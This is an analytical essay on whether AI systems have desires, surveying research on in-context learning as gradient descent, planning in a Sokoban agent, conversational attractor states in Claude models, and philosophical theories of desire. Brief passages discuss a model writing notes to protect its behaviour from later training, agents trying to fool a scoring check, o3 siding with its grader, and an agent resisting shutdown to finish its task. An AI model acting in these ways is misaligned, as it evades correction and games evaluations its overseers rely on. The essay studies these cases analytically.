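A trained network usually runs with its weights fixed, but it can still perform gradient descent on other numbers. Energy-based transformers are designed to do this when they improve an answer step by step, and some researchers think that ordinary transformers learn to do it without being designed to.

### Gradient steps inside an attention layer

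If a prompt contains a few English words with their French translations, a language model will often translate the next word correctly, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that transformers do this by running gradient descent on the examples.

A case with single numbers shows how their construction works. Suppose the prompt says that an input of 1 gives 2 and an input of 2 gives 4, and asks what 3 gives. A simple learner predicts the output as W times the input, starts at W = 0, and measures its loss as half the average squared error. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent changes W by

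ΔW = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / 2 = 1

so the prediction for 3 is 3. A second step raises W to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, which is closer to the correct answer of 6.

An attention layer can reach the same prediction without storing W. It multiplies the query, 3, by the keys, 1 and 2, to get matches of 3 and 6. It then multiplies these by their values, 2 and 4, and adds the results to get 30. Scaling by 0.1 gives 3. This is the same sum as before, done in a different order. The layer also subtracts its predictions for the two examples from their outputs, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer uses these errors to add 1.5 to the prediction. Each layer therefore does one step of gradient descent. The construction uses *linear attention*, which leaves out the exponentials that ordinary attention applies to the matches.

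To see whether training finds this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on a stream of random problems with ten examples each. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were nearly the same as the constructed ones. The layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent on inputs larger than any in training, which is better evidence than agreement on easy cases. A possible explanation, from *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), is that a single layer of this kind can't do better than one gradient step. Deeper networks behaved like an improved version of gradient descent and beat the plain version. A single layer of ordinary attention did not match gradient descent, though two attention heads together can come close.

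Von Oswald and colleagues called their networks learned optimisers, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense of the term, and suggested that language models learn from prompts in a similar way. They acknowledged that their evidence came from small networks and simple problems.

### The dispute over real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that those small networks were trained only on the kind of problem they were tested on, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. The construction also requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, but in LLaMA-7B, a real language model, far fewer are even close to zero.

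Shen and colleagues base their main argument on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages over them, so their order makes no difference. But when they gave LLaMA the same eight examples in ten different orders, its predictions varied, and by more than those of copies trained on the examples with stochastic gradient descent, which can depend on order. Training on a handful of examples also worked less well than putting them in the prompt. A copy trained on eight news stories classified new ones with 42% accuracy, and it took 512 stories to reach 69%, which is comparable to what a prompt achieves with far fewer.

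These results are strong evidence that prompting a model with examples is not equivalent to training the model on them. They are weaker evidence against a small learner hidden inside the model, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few guesses about which weights such a learner might use.

Earlier work had reported that prompts and training shift a language model's activations in similar directions. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison with untrained networks, which can't learn from a prompt. By one of the two measures, the untrained networks scored at least as well as the trained one on four of five datasets. Deutch and colleagues also point out that when a network reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers, whereas in gradient descent the change to a layer depends on the later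 layers too. A version of gradient descent without this dependence resembled in-context learning more closely, though the similarity was still low.

In a more abstract result, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025, *Learning without training*) prove that adding text to a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer block's output as leaving the text out and changing one of the block's weight matrices in a certain way. The weight change is only a second description of the same calculation, and the computer never makes it. They also show that as the prompt gets longer, the equivalent weights move in a way that can be written as gradient descent.

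They also point out that one can write any series of additive changes this way. Suppose a weight goes from 3 to 5 and then to 4. With a step size of 1, the first move is gradient descent on the loss −2W, and the second is gradient descent on the loss W. If we can choose a new loss after seeing each move, every movement counts as descent, even that of a marble pushed around by hand. The description is informative only if we could have named the loss beforehand. Dherin and colleagues show that this is possible for linear attention with suitable weights, where the loss is the ordinary squared error on the examples.

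Even where a network does descend such a loss, the descent is poor evidence that it has a goal. The loss measures how well a formula fits some numbers in the prompt. If a user supplies wrong examples, the network fits those, and it does nothing to obtain examples that are easier to fit. The descent is a step in computing an answer, as it was in the program that found the square root of two. A robot could use the same calculation to predict where a ball will land, but we would learn about the robot's goal from what it did with the prediction.

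### A plan inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one is on a target. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well, although its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 activations for every square of the board, and the network updates these activations three times before each move.

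Bush and colleagues first guessed what a plan would have to contain. For each square, it might record the direction from which the player will next step onto the square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, or that neither will happen. They then trained *linear probes*, which are simple weighted sums, to read this information from a single layer's 32 activations for the square. The probes predicted the player's later moves far better than similar probes given only the board. The combined readings for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

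The routes grew gradually, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, an obvious route appeared first, and a longer one that avoided an obstacle then replaced it. When the experimenters made the player stand still for five moves at the start, the readings became better predictors of what it would do.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the player normally takes, and a long one. They then changed the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the first step of the long route as planned. An edit counted as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route.

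| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Box takes the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |
| Random edits of similar size | 28–34% | 4–32% |

The edits worked much more often than random changes, so the plan helps cause the moves. The plan also appeared during training at about the same time as the ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

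This process resembles settling in a Hopfield network, because the activations approach a fairly stable pattern while the weights stay fixed. But the pattern is about boxes and squares outside the network, and the player acts on it. It also adapts to new circumstances, such as walls that appear or vanish mid-level. This makes it much closer to Minsky's description of a wanted state than anything in an optimiser or a Hopfield network is. The plan is about the world even though it is also a step in computing the next move.

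The plan's purpose is less clear. When the edits changed the route, the player still got the boxes onto the targets. But covering the targets and earning reward always went together in training, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun, so this result doesn't show which of the two the plan is for. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser would also require a separate score by which the network ranks plans, and Bush and colleagues didn't find one. Their evidence that the network evaluates its plans is a set of examples in which it replaces a bad route. A natural next experiment would be to edit which squares the network treats as targets and see whether the whole plan changes to match.

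### Weights that change during use

In *test-time training*, a program changes a network's weights while the network is in use. Google's Titans design, published around the start of 2025, includes a memory module that takes gradient steps as it reads. Its loss measures how badly the module recalls what it has just read, and the rest of the network stays fixed. In SEAL, a 2025 system from MIT, a language model writes its own study notes, and a program then trains the model on them. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, continues reinforcement learning on one hard problem at a time, to find a single excellent solution instead of doing well on average. *Continual learning* extends the idea over a series of tasks. It remains difficult because new updates tend to damage what the network learned before, as happened with SEAL.

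Such systems run two processes at once, and these can work against each other. Suppose the lamp robot, with weights of 0.9 for the lamp and 0.1 for the corner, continues to learn after it leaves the training room. The lamp is now in the west, but the loss is still lowest at a score of 1, which means going east. The robot's score is −0.8, as before, so it sets off towards the lamp. One gradient step of size 0.25 then changes the weights to 0 and 1, and the robot turns round and heads for the empty corner.

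The policy persists in following the lamp, and the weight process persists in lowering the loss. Here the weight process lowers the loss by removing the policy's goal of following the lamp. An observer who saw only the robot's path might conclude that the robot had changed its mind.

SEAL complicates this further, because the model's own output helps determine how its weights change. A policy trained this way could in principle write notes that protect its current behaviour from later training. That would be evidence that the policy has a goal. Gradient descent would not explain it, because the update rule does not favour one low-loss policy over another.

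### Conversations that drift to the same place

Settling can also happen outside a network, when a model's output becomes part of its next input. The text is then the state of the system, and the model is the rule that changes it.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing published in May 2025. The testers connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts, such as a statement that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or the nature of their own existence. By the 30th turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and profuse gratitude, often with Sanskrit phrases, emoji or near-empty messages to represent silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation across 200 conversations, and one conversation contained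 2,725 spiral emoji.

Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that nobody had trained the model to produce it. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

Later Claude models drift to other topics. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's more recent tests, lists the most common topic for several models, again from 200 conversations of 30 turns. For Sonnet 4 it was consciousness (about 72% of conversations), for Haiku 4.5 the conversation itself (about 50%), and for Opus 4.6 "performativity" (about 46%). The figure for consciousness in Opus 4 was only about 35% here, probably because the conversations were counted differently, since a conversation can explore consciousness without having it as its main topic.

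Models from other companies settle into different patterns. According to *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, an informal study with five open-ended prompts, two copies of GPT-5.2 tend to end up designing procedures and frameworks. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. When a model debated itself, the conversation moved towards a region that depended more on the model than on the topic. Debates between two different models usually ended somewhere between their regions.

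Repeated paraphrasing produces a simpler attractor. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. One might expect the wording to wander further and further. Instead, it began to alternate between two versions. For one sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini kept switching between "safeguard" and "protection". Wang and colleagues measured the pattern as

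τ = 1 − average difference between each version and the one two rounds earlier

where the difference is the number of character edits, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60 and GPT-4o scored 0.81. For comparison, a direct paraphrase in their tests differed from its source by 0.68, which corresponds to a score of 0.32.

The cycle also continued when the experimenters alternated between models or switched prompts at random. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after every round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. When the model had to avoid its last two versions instead of one, it fell into a three-step cycle. Wang and colleagues suggest that models grow increasingly confident in a few wordings, and that the old version is always a good paraphrase of the new one. Their procedure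 encouraged this by generating ten candidates in each round and keeping the most probable. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the cycle.

The paraphrasing system recovers from disturbances because a loop feeds each version back in, and it would be odd to say that a model wants to alternate between "safeguard" and "protection". The spiritual conversations come from a similar loop, which is a reason for caution about inferring from them what a model wants.

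### Preference or drift

Claude Opus 4 may steer towards spiritual conversation when it is free to because it likes it. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues instead that the model has only a slight bias towards spiritual themes, which is amplified as each message builds on the last and makes the conversation a little more spiritual.

This can happen even if the bias is too small to show much in any single message. As an invented example, suppose a message has a 1% chance of being spiritual at the start, and each turn raises the odds by 30%. The chance is still only about 6% after seven turns, but it is about 96% after 30.

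A related explanation is that the models are in an unfamiliar situation and fall back on the repetitive text that a base model tends to produce. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* explored this by looking at OLMo, an open model, at several stages of training. At one stage, every conversation became an exact two-step loop of polite phrases. Late in reinforcement learning, four out of five conversations ended in short meditative messages. The finished model's conversations had no single characteristic theme. Training clearly affects where conversations end up, but the loops of polite phrases look more like a failure to find anything to say than a preference for politeness.

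The easiest test is whether a model returns to its theme after an interruption. In the same study, the experimenter gave copies of GPT-5.2 a list of rules against designing systems or frameworks. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the copies were building a branching decision procedure. When the experimenter combined the rules with an instruction to talk about climbing, the copies stayed on climbing in all three runs, though they analysed it in the same technical style.

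Such a return doesn't distinguish between the two readings, because a biased loop also returns to its attractor, as the paraphrases did. Replacing the whole conversation with neutral text would be more informative. If the theme depends on accumulated text, it should then take as long to build up as it did the first time, whereas a model that prefers the theme should bring it up at the first good opportunity.

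Choices are better evidence, and Anthropic's results support drift. When the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching the spiritual stage. When Opus 4 chose between pairs of tasks, it showed no consistent preference for any topic, but it avoided harmful tasks, ranking 87.2% of them below doing nothing. It also tended to end conversations with simulated users who asked for harmful content. Its aversion to harm therefore appears in separate choices, without a long conversation to amplify it, while its attraction to spiritual themes has so far appeared mainly in long conversations.

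This evidence is not conclusive. Copies that stopped after seven turns may not have foreseen where the conversation was going, and ending a conversation politely may be a trained habit. The task test used broad topics such as science and the humanities, which may have hidden a narrower preference. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, the model described them as joyful and worth continuing, but a model with a slight bias towards warm, spiritual language would probably respond that way whichever reading is correct.

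The strongest sign of a preference would be the model giving something up for the theme. An experimenter could offer Opus 4 a choice, in a fresh conversation each time, between finishing a task it usually chooses and continuing a spiritual exchange, and vary what it loses by choosing the exchange. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung have run experiments of this general kind, in which language models choose conversation topics in a virtual environment and receive penalties and rewards for their choices. But none of the experiments on the spiritual conversations made the model give anything up to reach or continue them.

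## Which process a desire attribution is about

Suppose a company trains a language model, calls its assistant Robin, and gives it a web browser and a folder of notes so that it can arrange travel. A customer asks to get to Leeds by train for under £40. The trains aren't running, so Robin books a coach. A friend tells the customer, "It really wanted to get you there." The "it" could refer to any of at least five things.

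| Candidate | What we might say it wants | What would count as getting it | How long the desire could last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training process: optimiser, data and changing weights | a lower loss, or more reward | the number moves the right way | until training ends |
| The fixed network: the finished file of weights | replies of the kind that scored well in training | each reply is of that kind | as long as somebody keeps the file |
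| One run: the network at work on one conversation | this customer in Leeds | he arrives | until the conversation ends |
| The character: Robin, as the text presents it | happy travellers | the travellers are happy | as long as the model stays in the role |
| The agent built around the model: model, notes, tools and the program that keeps calling the model | whatever goal is in the notes, such as a month's trips within budget | the trips come in under budget | until somebody edits the notes |

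The fixed network is the hardest to credit with any particular desire, because the same weights serve one customer who is going to Leeds and another who wants a poem about it. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that an abstract model such as GPT-4 can't cause anything, so settles on a physical copy running on a server, but also sees a case for choosing the short-lived activity in a single chat session. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explore this option too in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They suggest that a session in which a model plays chess is one agent, which aims to win and has no interest in poetry, and that a session in which it writes poems is another.

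The character is a stranger candidate for what a desire attribution is about. Hamlet wants revenge, but no actual person has that desire and nobody could satisfy it. In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan considers the view that chatbots are only playing roles, and asks whether it could ever make sense to talk of consciousness in such a case. Robin differs from Hamlet because its lines have effects outside the script, such as taking a seat on a real coach when the script has Robin book one.

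*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, by Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, describes agents built around a language model that keep their goals in ordinary language, where people can read them. The best-known example is Smallville, a simulated town with 25 inhabitants. The lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explain how it works. At each step, a program collects notes on a character's biography, goals, memories and recent observations, asks a language model what the character should do next, and carries out the answer. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and coordinated the event. The planning would probably continue if an engineer replaced the language model with another company's and kept the notes, but it would stop if the engineer kept the model and deleted the notes.

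### Acting on something like a belief

Robert Stalnaker's version of the motivational theory, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defines both beliefs and desires as dispositions to act. To believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true.

Robin's run fits this well. Robin read that the trains were not running, and if that is true, booking a coach is a good way to get someone to Leeds. If the notice was a mistake, the booking wasted money but still made sense given what Robin had read. The same belief can also serve a different desire. If the customer had already bought a train ticket and wanted his money back, Robin would have looked for a refund form.

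A gradient step can sometimes fit the theory too. The estimated slope would be the belief, the change in the weights the action, and a lower loss the desired outcome. In the one-weight bowl with a curvature of 10, a weight of 1 has a slope of 10 and a loss of 5. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves to 0.5 and the loss falls to 1.25. If an unrepresentative batch of examples gave a slope with the wrong sign, the weight would move in the wrong direction, much as a person can make a mistake by acting on a false belief.

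The match fails at a step size of 0.21. The weight jumps to −1.1 and the loss rises to 6.05, even though the step was based on a true belief about the slope. Every later step raises the loss further. We could still attribute the desire to the optimiser if we also attributed a belief that the slope stays the same however far the weight moves. If that were true, the step would lower the loss by 21, to −16. But the loss in this bowl can't go below zero, and the optimiser would have to keep its belief through repeated overshoots. Attributing a belief that no evidence can change adds nothing to the update rule, which already predicts every step.

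The philosopher Grace Helton also raises a problem for trained models. She argues that people believe something only if they are able to give it up when the evidence is strongly against it, and a network with fixed weights may seem unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence within a conversation, as when they learn from examples in a prompt. They distinguish the information stored in the weights, which stays the same, from the representations in the activations, which change. This favours attributing beliefs, and therefore desires, to a single run rather than to the fixed network. The run's beliefs disappear when the conversation ends, but people also forget things they believed, so this need not count against the view.

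The motivational theory has a well-known problem that is not specific to AI. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) recounts Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The theory implies that he wants the radios on, but most people think he doesn't. If they are right, Robin's reliable efforts to get people to Leeds may not amount to a desire either.

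### Wanting as treating something as a reward

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's *reward theory* avoids the problem by defining desire through learning. On their account, to desire P is to "constitute P as a reward", and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. They describe an inexperienced dancer, Juan, who steps back in sync with his partner and sees her smile. If the smile triggers a positive learning signal in his brain that makes him more likely to step that way again, he wanted the smile or something it stands for, such as her approval. Turning on radios triggers no such signal in Radioman, so he doesn't want them on.

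On this theory, a desire attribution could again be about training. In reinforcement learning, a reward function turns some event, such as a program passing its tests, into a number that changes the weights. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan applies the theory to learners with an actor and a critic, and concludes that they can plausibly have desires. These desires would be for whatever earns the reward, such as passed tests, rather than for a low loss, and they would belong to the whole learning system, including the reward function. The first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text, seems to involve no desires, because the model receives the right answer after each prediction instead of a reward.

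The theory implies that a model wants nothing once training ends and its weights stop changing, because nothing produces a learning signal any more and so nothing counts as a reward. This is odd, since the model behaves just as it did a minute earlier. Schroeder allows that people keep their desires under anaesthetic, because their brains are still organised so that the right thoughts would produce the signal. The same isn't true of a frozen model, because its reward function was a separate program, which the company doesn't include with the weights. The model is more like a person who has lost the brain's reward system altogether but still behaves as before.

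A defender of the theory could accept this, or look for a second reward system inside the running network. The network that learned to switch levers is a possible example, since the payouts it receives change what it does next.

Pober proposes a different revision. The brain's reward system continually calculates how much reward it is receiving and how much it expects, and the difference is the learning signal. If Juan's brain expected 2 units and received 5, the signal is +3. Pober identifies desires with states of the part of this system that predicts reward, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder identify them with states of the part that registers received reward.

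One of Pober's examples is Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to be polite, and loves them. Her reward system would have responded to the taste all along, so the original theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs before she had tasted them. In addiction, a more serious case, the brain keeps predicting more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder regard this as a bad prediction that doesn't change the person's real desires, and they argue that addiction can therefore make people less responsible for what they do. This argument fails if desires are predictions of reward, because addiction then does change what the person wants.

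The revision also changes what the theory implies about systems whose weights are fixed. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, estimates how much reward will follow each possible move and makes the move with the highest estimate. Once its weights are fixed, it no longer learns from reward, but it still makes these estimates and acts on them. It would therefore lose its desires under the original theory but could keep them under Pober's. Pober's argument concerns the brains of humans and other mammals, so applying it to DQN is a stretch, but no more of one than Tan's use of the original theory.

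The theories can attribute three different desires to the CoinRun agent. On the original reward theory, the learning system wanted coins, which earned the reward. On Pober's theory, it wanted to be just in front of the final wall, where its critic predicted the most reward. On the motivational theory, it wanted to go right, and only this desire predicts where the agent went.

### Two jobs for one signal

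De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, explains why it is hard to say what reward is in a mind. Reward has to be simple enough to match the innate signals that drive learning, and it has to be what the mind is ultimately trying to get. If reward is an innate signal, such as the brain's response to food or sex, then people care about science or their friends only as a means to more of the signal, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produced it. If reward is instead success in the goals people acquire, such as proving a theorem, it is unclear how they acquire a new goal, because learning needs something to aim at.

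De Font-Reaulx solves this by separating the two jobs. Reward signals are evidence about value, as light reaching the eye is evidence of distance. The mind aims at the value and uses the signal to estimate it. On this view, a person who discovers the button has a reason not to trust the signal it produces, just as we discount an optical illusion once we know how it works. The method fails if the signal is consistently misleading. For example, a person who aims to eat healthily but whose reward signal responds to sugar will learn the wrong thing.

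In AI, this solution would apply only to a system that represents some value for which the reward is evidence. A simple policy-gradient method needs no such representation, but a language model might have one. It could aim to do what users want and treat its grader's marks as evidence of that. Such a model should ignore the marks once it learns that the grader and the users disagree. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with the grader, so its training doesn't seem to have been producing a model of this kind.

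### Agents with the right history

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also gives learning a central place but reaches a different conclusion about frozen systems. Butlin argues that an agent is something whose responses to its circumstances come at least partly from learning that is sensitive to *instrumental value*, which is how much an output helps to bring about good results later.

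Butlin contrasts DQN with AlexNet, a program that labels photographs. AlexNet gets the correct label after each training photograph, and its answer has no effect on which photograph comes next, so unlike DQN, it can never learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Suppose that grabbing a coin gives DQN an immediate reward of 2, while opening a door gives no reward but leads to a chest worth 10. Suppose too that the discount factor is 0.9 and that each estimate jumps straight to its new value. When DQN first reaches the chest, its estimate of the value of walking to it rises from 0 to 10. The next time DQN opens the door, its estimate of the value of doing so rises from 0 to 9, and from then on it prefers the door to the coin.

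By this standard, a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions in training don't affect what it reads next. A coding model that went through reinforcement learning on long tasks, where early choices affect later ones, should count as one. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems that use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense.

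Butlin counts a frozen system as an agent if its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. This is more plausible than saying that agency ends with the last weight update, but it makes agency depend on how a system was trained. Butlin says that a second network trained to copy DQN, by being given the correct move for every screen, would not be an agent. If the copy happened to end up with exactly the same weights as DQN, then DQN would be an agent when it ran and the copy wouldn't, although no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. Butlin accepts this kind of result even for people, and agrees that a perfect replica of a human being, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

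A system's history helps us say what counts as success for it. By this standard, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was failing at its goal, much as a diseased heart fails at its function. Butlin distinguishes having a goal in this sense from a person's having a goal in mind. Someone who wants to know what the agent will do next should therefore look at its policy.

Being an agent may also not be enough for having desires. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that Butlin has since argued that the inhabitants of Smallville are agents but probably lack desires. On his account, a desire must play a part in practical reasoning and come from a process that tends to make a system's desires fit together, for example through frustration when they conflict. Smallville's inhabitants reflect on their memories, but their designers fixed their goals.

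The demand for the right process seems too strict. A newborn baby wants milk, though it has hardly had time to reconcile that with anything else. But according to PhilPeople, an index of philosophers' work, Butlin argues in an earlier paper that hunger is a basic drive and not a desire. That makes the position consistent, but it uses "desire" more narrowly than people ordinarily do. The friend who said that Robin wanted to get the customer to Leeds probably meant something less demanding.

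### The attribution that predicts best

*Interpretationists* hold that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain and predict its behaviour, regardless of what is going on inside it. In the version that Frankish takes from Daniel Dennett, we can predict what a thing will do in three ways: by using physics, by assuming that it will work as designed, or by working out what it ought to believe and want and assuming that it will act rationally. If the third method reliably predicts a great deal that the others can't feasibly predict, the thing really has those beliefs and desires.

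The marble seems to fail this test. We can use its equation of motion to calculate exactly where it will be at every moment, while knowing that it "wants" to be at the bottom lets us predict only which way it will go. But the result depends on what the observer knows. For someone who knows no physics, the desire might be the best predictor available, so the marble would have a desire relative to that person but not relative to the rest of us. Minsky was content with this kind of result, though he admits in *Intentions* that his idea of a goal doesn't capture everything people mean by having one. Abel and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference.

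Dennett wanted more objectivity than that. As Frankish explains, an interpreter may be picking up a pattern that really exists in a system's behaviour, whether or not anyone notices it. The marble's movement towards the centre is also a real pattern, though a very simple one. Dennett also says we should never attribute more than the predictions require. He accepts that it can be useful to say a thermostat believes something is too hot, but because it can't tell a room from anything else, the belief can only be that *something* is too *something*. We would attribute even less to a marble in a bowl. It has at most one desire, and we can predict what it will do without mentioning beliefs. So interpretationism may still allow that the ball has a desire, but one too minimal to worry anybody.

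Attributing a desire to the training process works no better. If we say that it wants a low loss, we can predict that the loss will tend to fall. The update rule already predicts this, and it also explains why the loss sometimes jumps and why the sharpness hovers near a certain value. The attribution is useful shorthand for engineers, but it gives them no new predictions.

A trained language model is different, because nobody can predict its answers by following billions of weights. Frankish illustrates this by asking ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Balzac. It said that he married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv that day too. It also said that a reader called Sally should go there if she wants to visit the town where her favourite author married. The easiest way to predict these answers is to assume the model believes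 Balzac married in Berdychiv. Frankish concludes that such models have millions of beliefs.

Dennett's method attributes the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. A language model doesn't need food, safety or friends, and it gains nothing from informing or comforting someone. Frankish therefore gives it a single desire, to play the "chat game", in which the player responds to each text as a cooperative speaker would. A chess computer likewise wants only to play chess. Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", where "conative" means to do with wanting. He also considers whether a model might want to predict the next word instead. That attribution would be far less useful, because we would have to know the model's beliefs about every sequence of words to predict what it would do.

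The chat game fits a 2023 chatbot better than it fits current agents. It could explain why Robin books the coach, since that is the cooperative thing to do, but not why the agents in OpenAI's security tests spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. A desire to satisfy the scorer predicts that behavior much better, which by Dennett's standard is a good reason to attribute the desire to the agents. The argument from needs is also weak, because Frankish accepts that a chess computer has a desire to play chess, even though it has no more need to play than a language model has to inform people.

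Others think that something deeper is missing. *Desire homuncularism*, a conference abstract, starts from a view Dennett came to late in his career, that genuine minds need parts with simple desires of their own. It compares a company with a volunteer club. A company that replaces an employee still aims at profit, but a club's aims shift when its members change, because those aims are made up of the members' wishes. A brain might be like the club, with its living cells as the members. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and perhaps language models, would be more like the company, with a goal that none of their parts share.

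An agent that is indifferent to its goals could still resist being shut down if staying on helps with its task, just as a chess program that cares about nothing will still take your queen if that helps it to win. So it doesn't follow that a system of this kind would be easier to shut down safely because it would be indifferent to its goals, as the abstract suggests.

### How stable the desires are

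Goldstein and Levinstein are more sympathetic than Frankish to the idea that language models have desires, but they leave the question open. They think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, and that coding agents, which make a plan, write and test code, and try again when something fails, behave much as if they had beliefs, desires and intentions. But users set these agents' goals, the agents often remember nothing from one session to the next, and their behaviour may come from a mix of influences with no clear order of priority.

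The first of these points is weak, since a taxi driver who takes a passenger to the station also gets the goal from somebody else. Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. If a slight change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see it as pursuing one goal by many means. Treating each session as a separate agent would help, as would finding a stable goal behind the variety, such as pleasing the user. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that nobody should treat language model agents as normal agents with coherent goals. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends a modest version of the opposite view. It argues that our everyday practice of attributing beliefs and desires gives us some reason to attribute them to language models too, because these states demand much less than consciousness does. Further evidence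 could override that reason.

Researchers have begun to collect such evidence. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave economic games to a range of open models, most of them fairly small. In one game, the model divides a sum of money between itself and another player, who has no say. Most models split it almost evenly. When the researchers disguised the task, for example as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Switching from first to third person also changed their choices.

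Cook and colleagues describe the even splits with a standard formula for people who dislike inequality. If a player keeps x out of £10, and x is at least 5, the value of the result to that player is

x − β(2x − 10)

Here 2x − 10 is how much more the player gets than the other person, and β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. With β at 0.6, an even split is worth 5 and keeping everything is worth 4. With β at 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6. A fairly small change in β can therefore switch the player from splitting evenly to keeping everything, although the change would be more gradual in Cook and colleagues' own model, which allows for some randomness.

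A choice that shifts with framing can still reflect a preference. Most people would share a windfall with a stranger more readily than they would give away half their money at a currency counter, but that doesn't mean they don't care about fairness. The models' behaviour in a simulated job search is better evidence of instability, because their decisions to accept or reject a series of offers were harder to explain by any consistent set of preferences. Cook and colleagues write that language models don't want anything because they aren't sentient. That follows if desire requires feeling, but on the motivational theory, sentience is irrelevant.

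Another experiment from 2026 tested whether models put more effort into getting what they say they prefer. Seven language models first chose between many pairs of outcomes, and their choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes for each model. The models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, for example, and elephants to cockroaches. The experimenters then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that good work would bring about an outcome from the top or the bottom third of their own ranking. A panel of three other models judged the writing.

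The promised outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task, even when that outcome was saving 1,000 lives. The models could have done better, because telling them to try harder improved their work on all four kinds of task. Calling the model a "world-class" writer instead of a "skilled" one helped on two of them. The experimenters also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and vocabulary. Telling the models to try harder moved 88% of these features in the direction the judges liked, while promising a preferred outcome moved 53% that way, about what chance would produce.

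One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the promises. The experimenters reply that harmful outcomes, such as funding for biological weapons, did make the work worse when they appeared in the same kind of prompt. This answer is reasonable but not decisive, since a model might react to a mention of biological weapons without believing that its essay will pay for any. The models may also have learned to respond to requests for effort and ignore stakes, in which case their preferences might still show in the tasks they take on.

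Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who infers a model's desires from its choices between descriptions. On the motivational theory, a desire to save lives should affect what the model does when it believes it can save some. There is better evidence for an aversion to harm, because it affected the quality of the work here and the choice of tasks in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. The effect of the word "world-class" suggests that the quality of a model's work may depend more on the character it is playing than on anything it says it wants.

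### What would satisfy the desire

If lowering the loss were a desire, only training could satisfy it. No program computes a loss while Robin is in use, so it would make no difference to the desire whether Robin got every customer to Leeds or stranded them all in Doncaster. The desire would also be very easy to satisfy, because the loss would soon fall almost to zero if engineers replaced the training text with a million copies of one sentence.

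If instead the policy has the desire, the run that books the coach gets what it wants when the customer reaches Leeds. A low training loss contributes to this only by having made the network good at its job.

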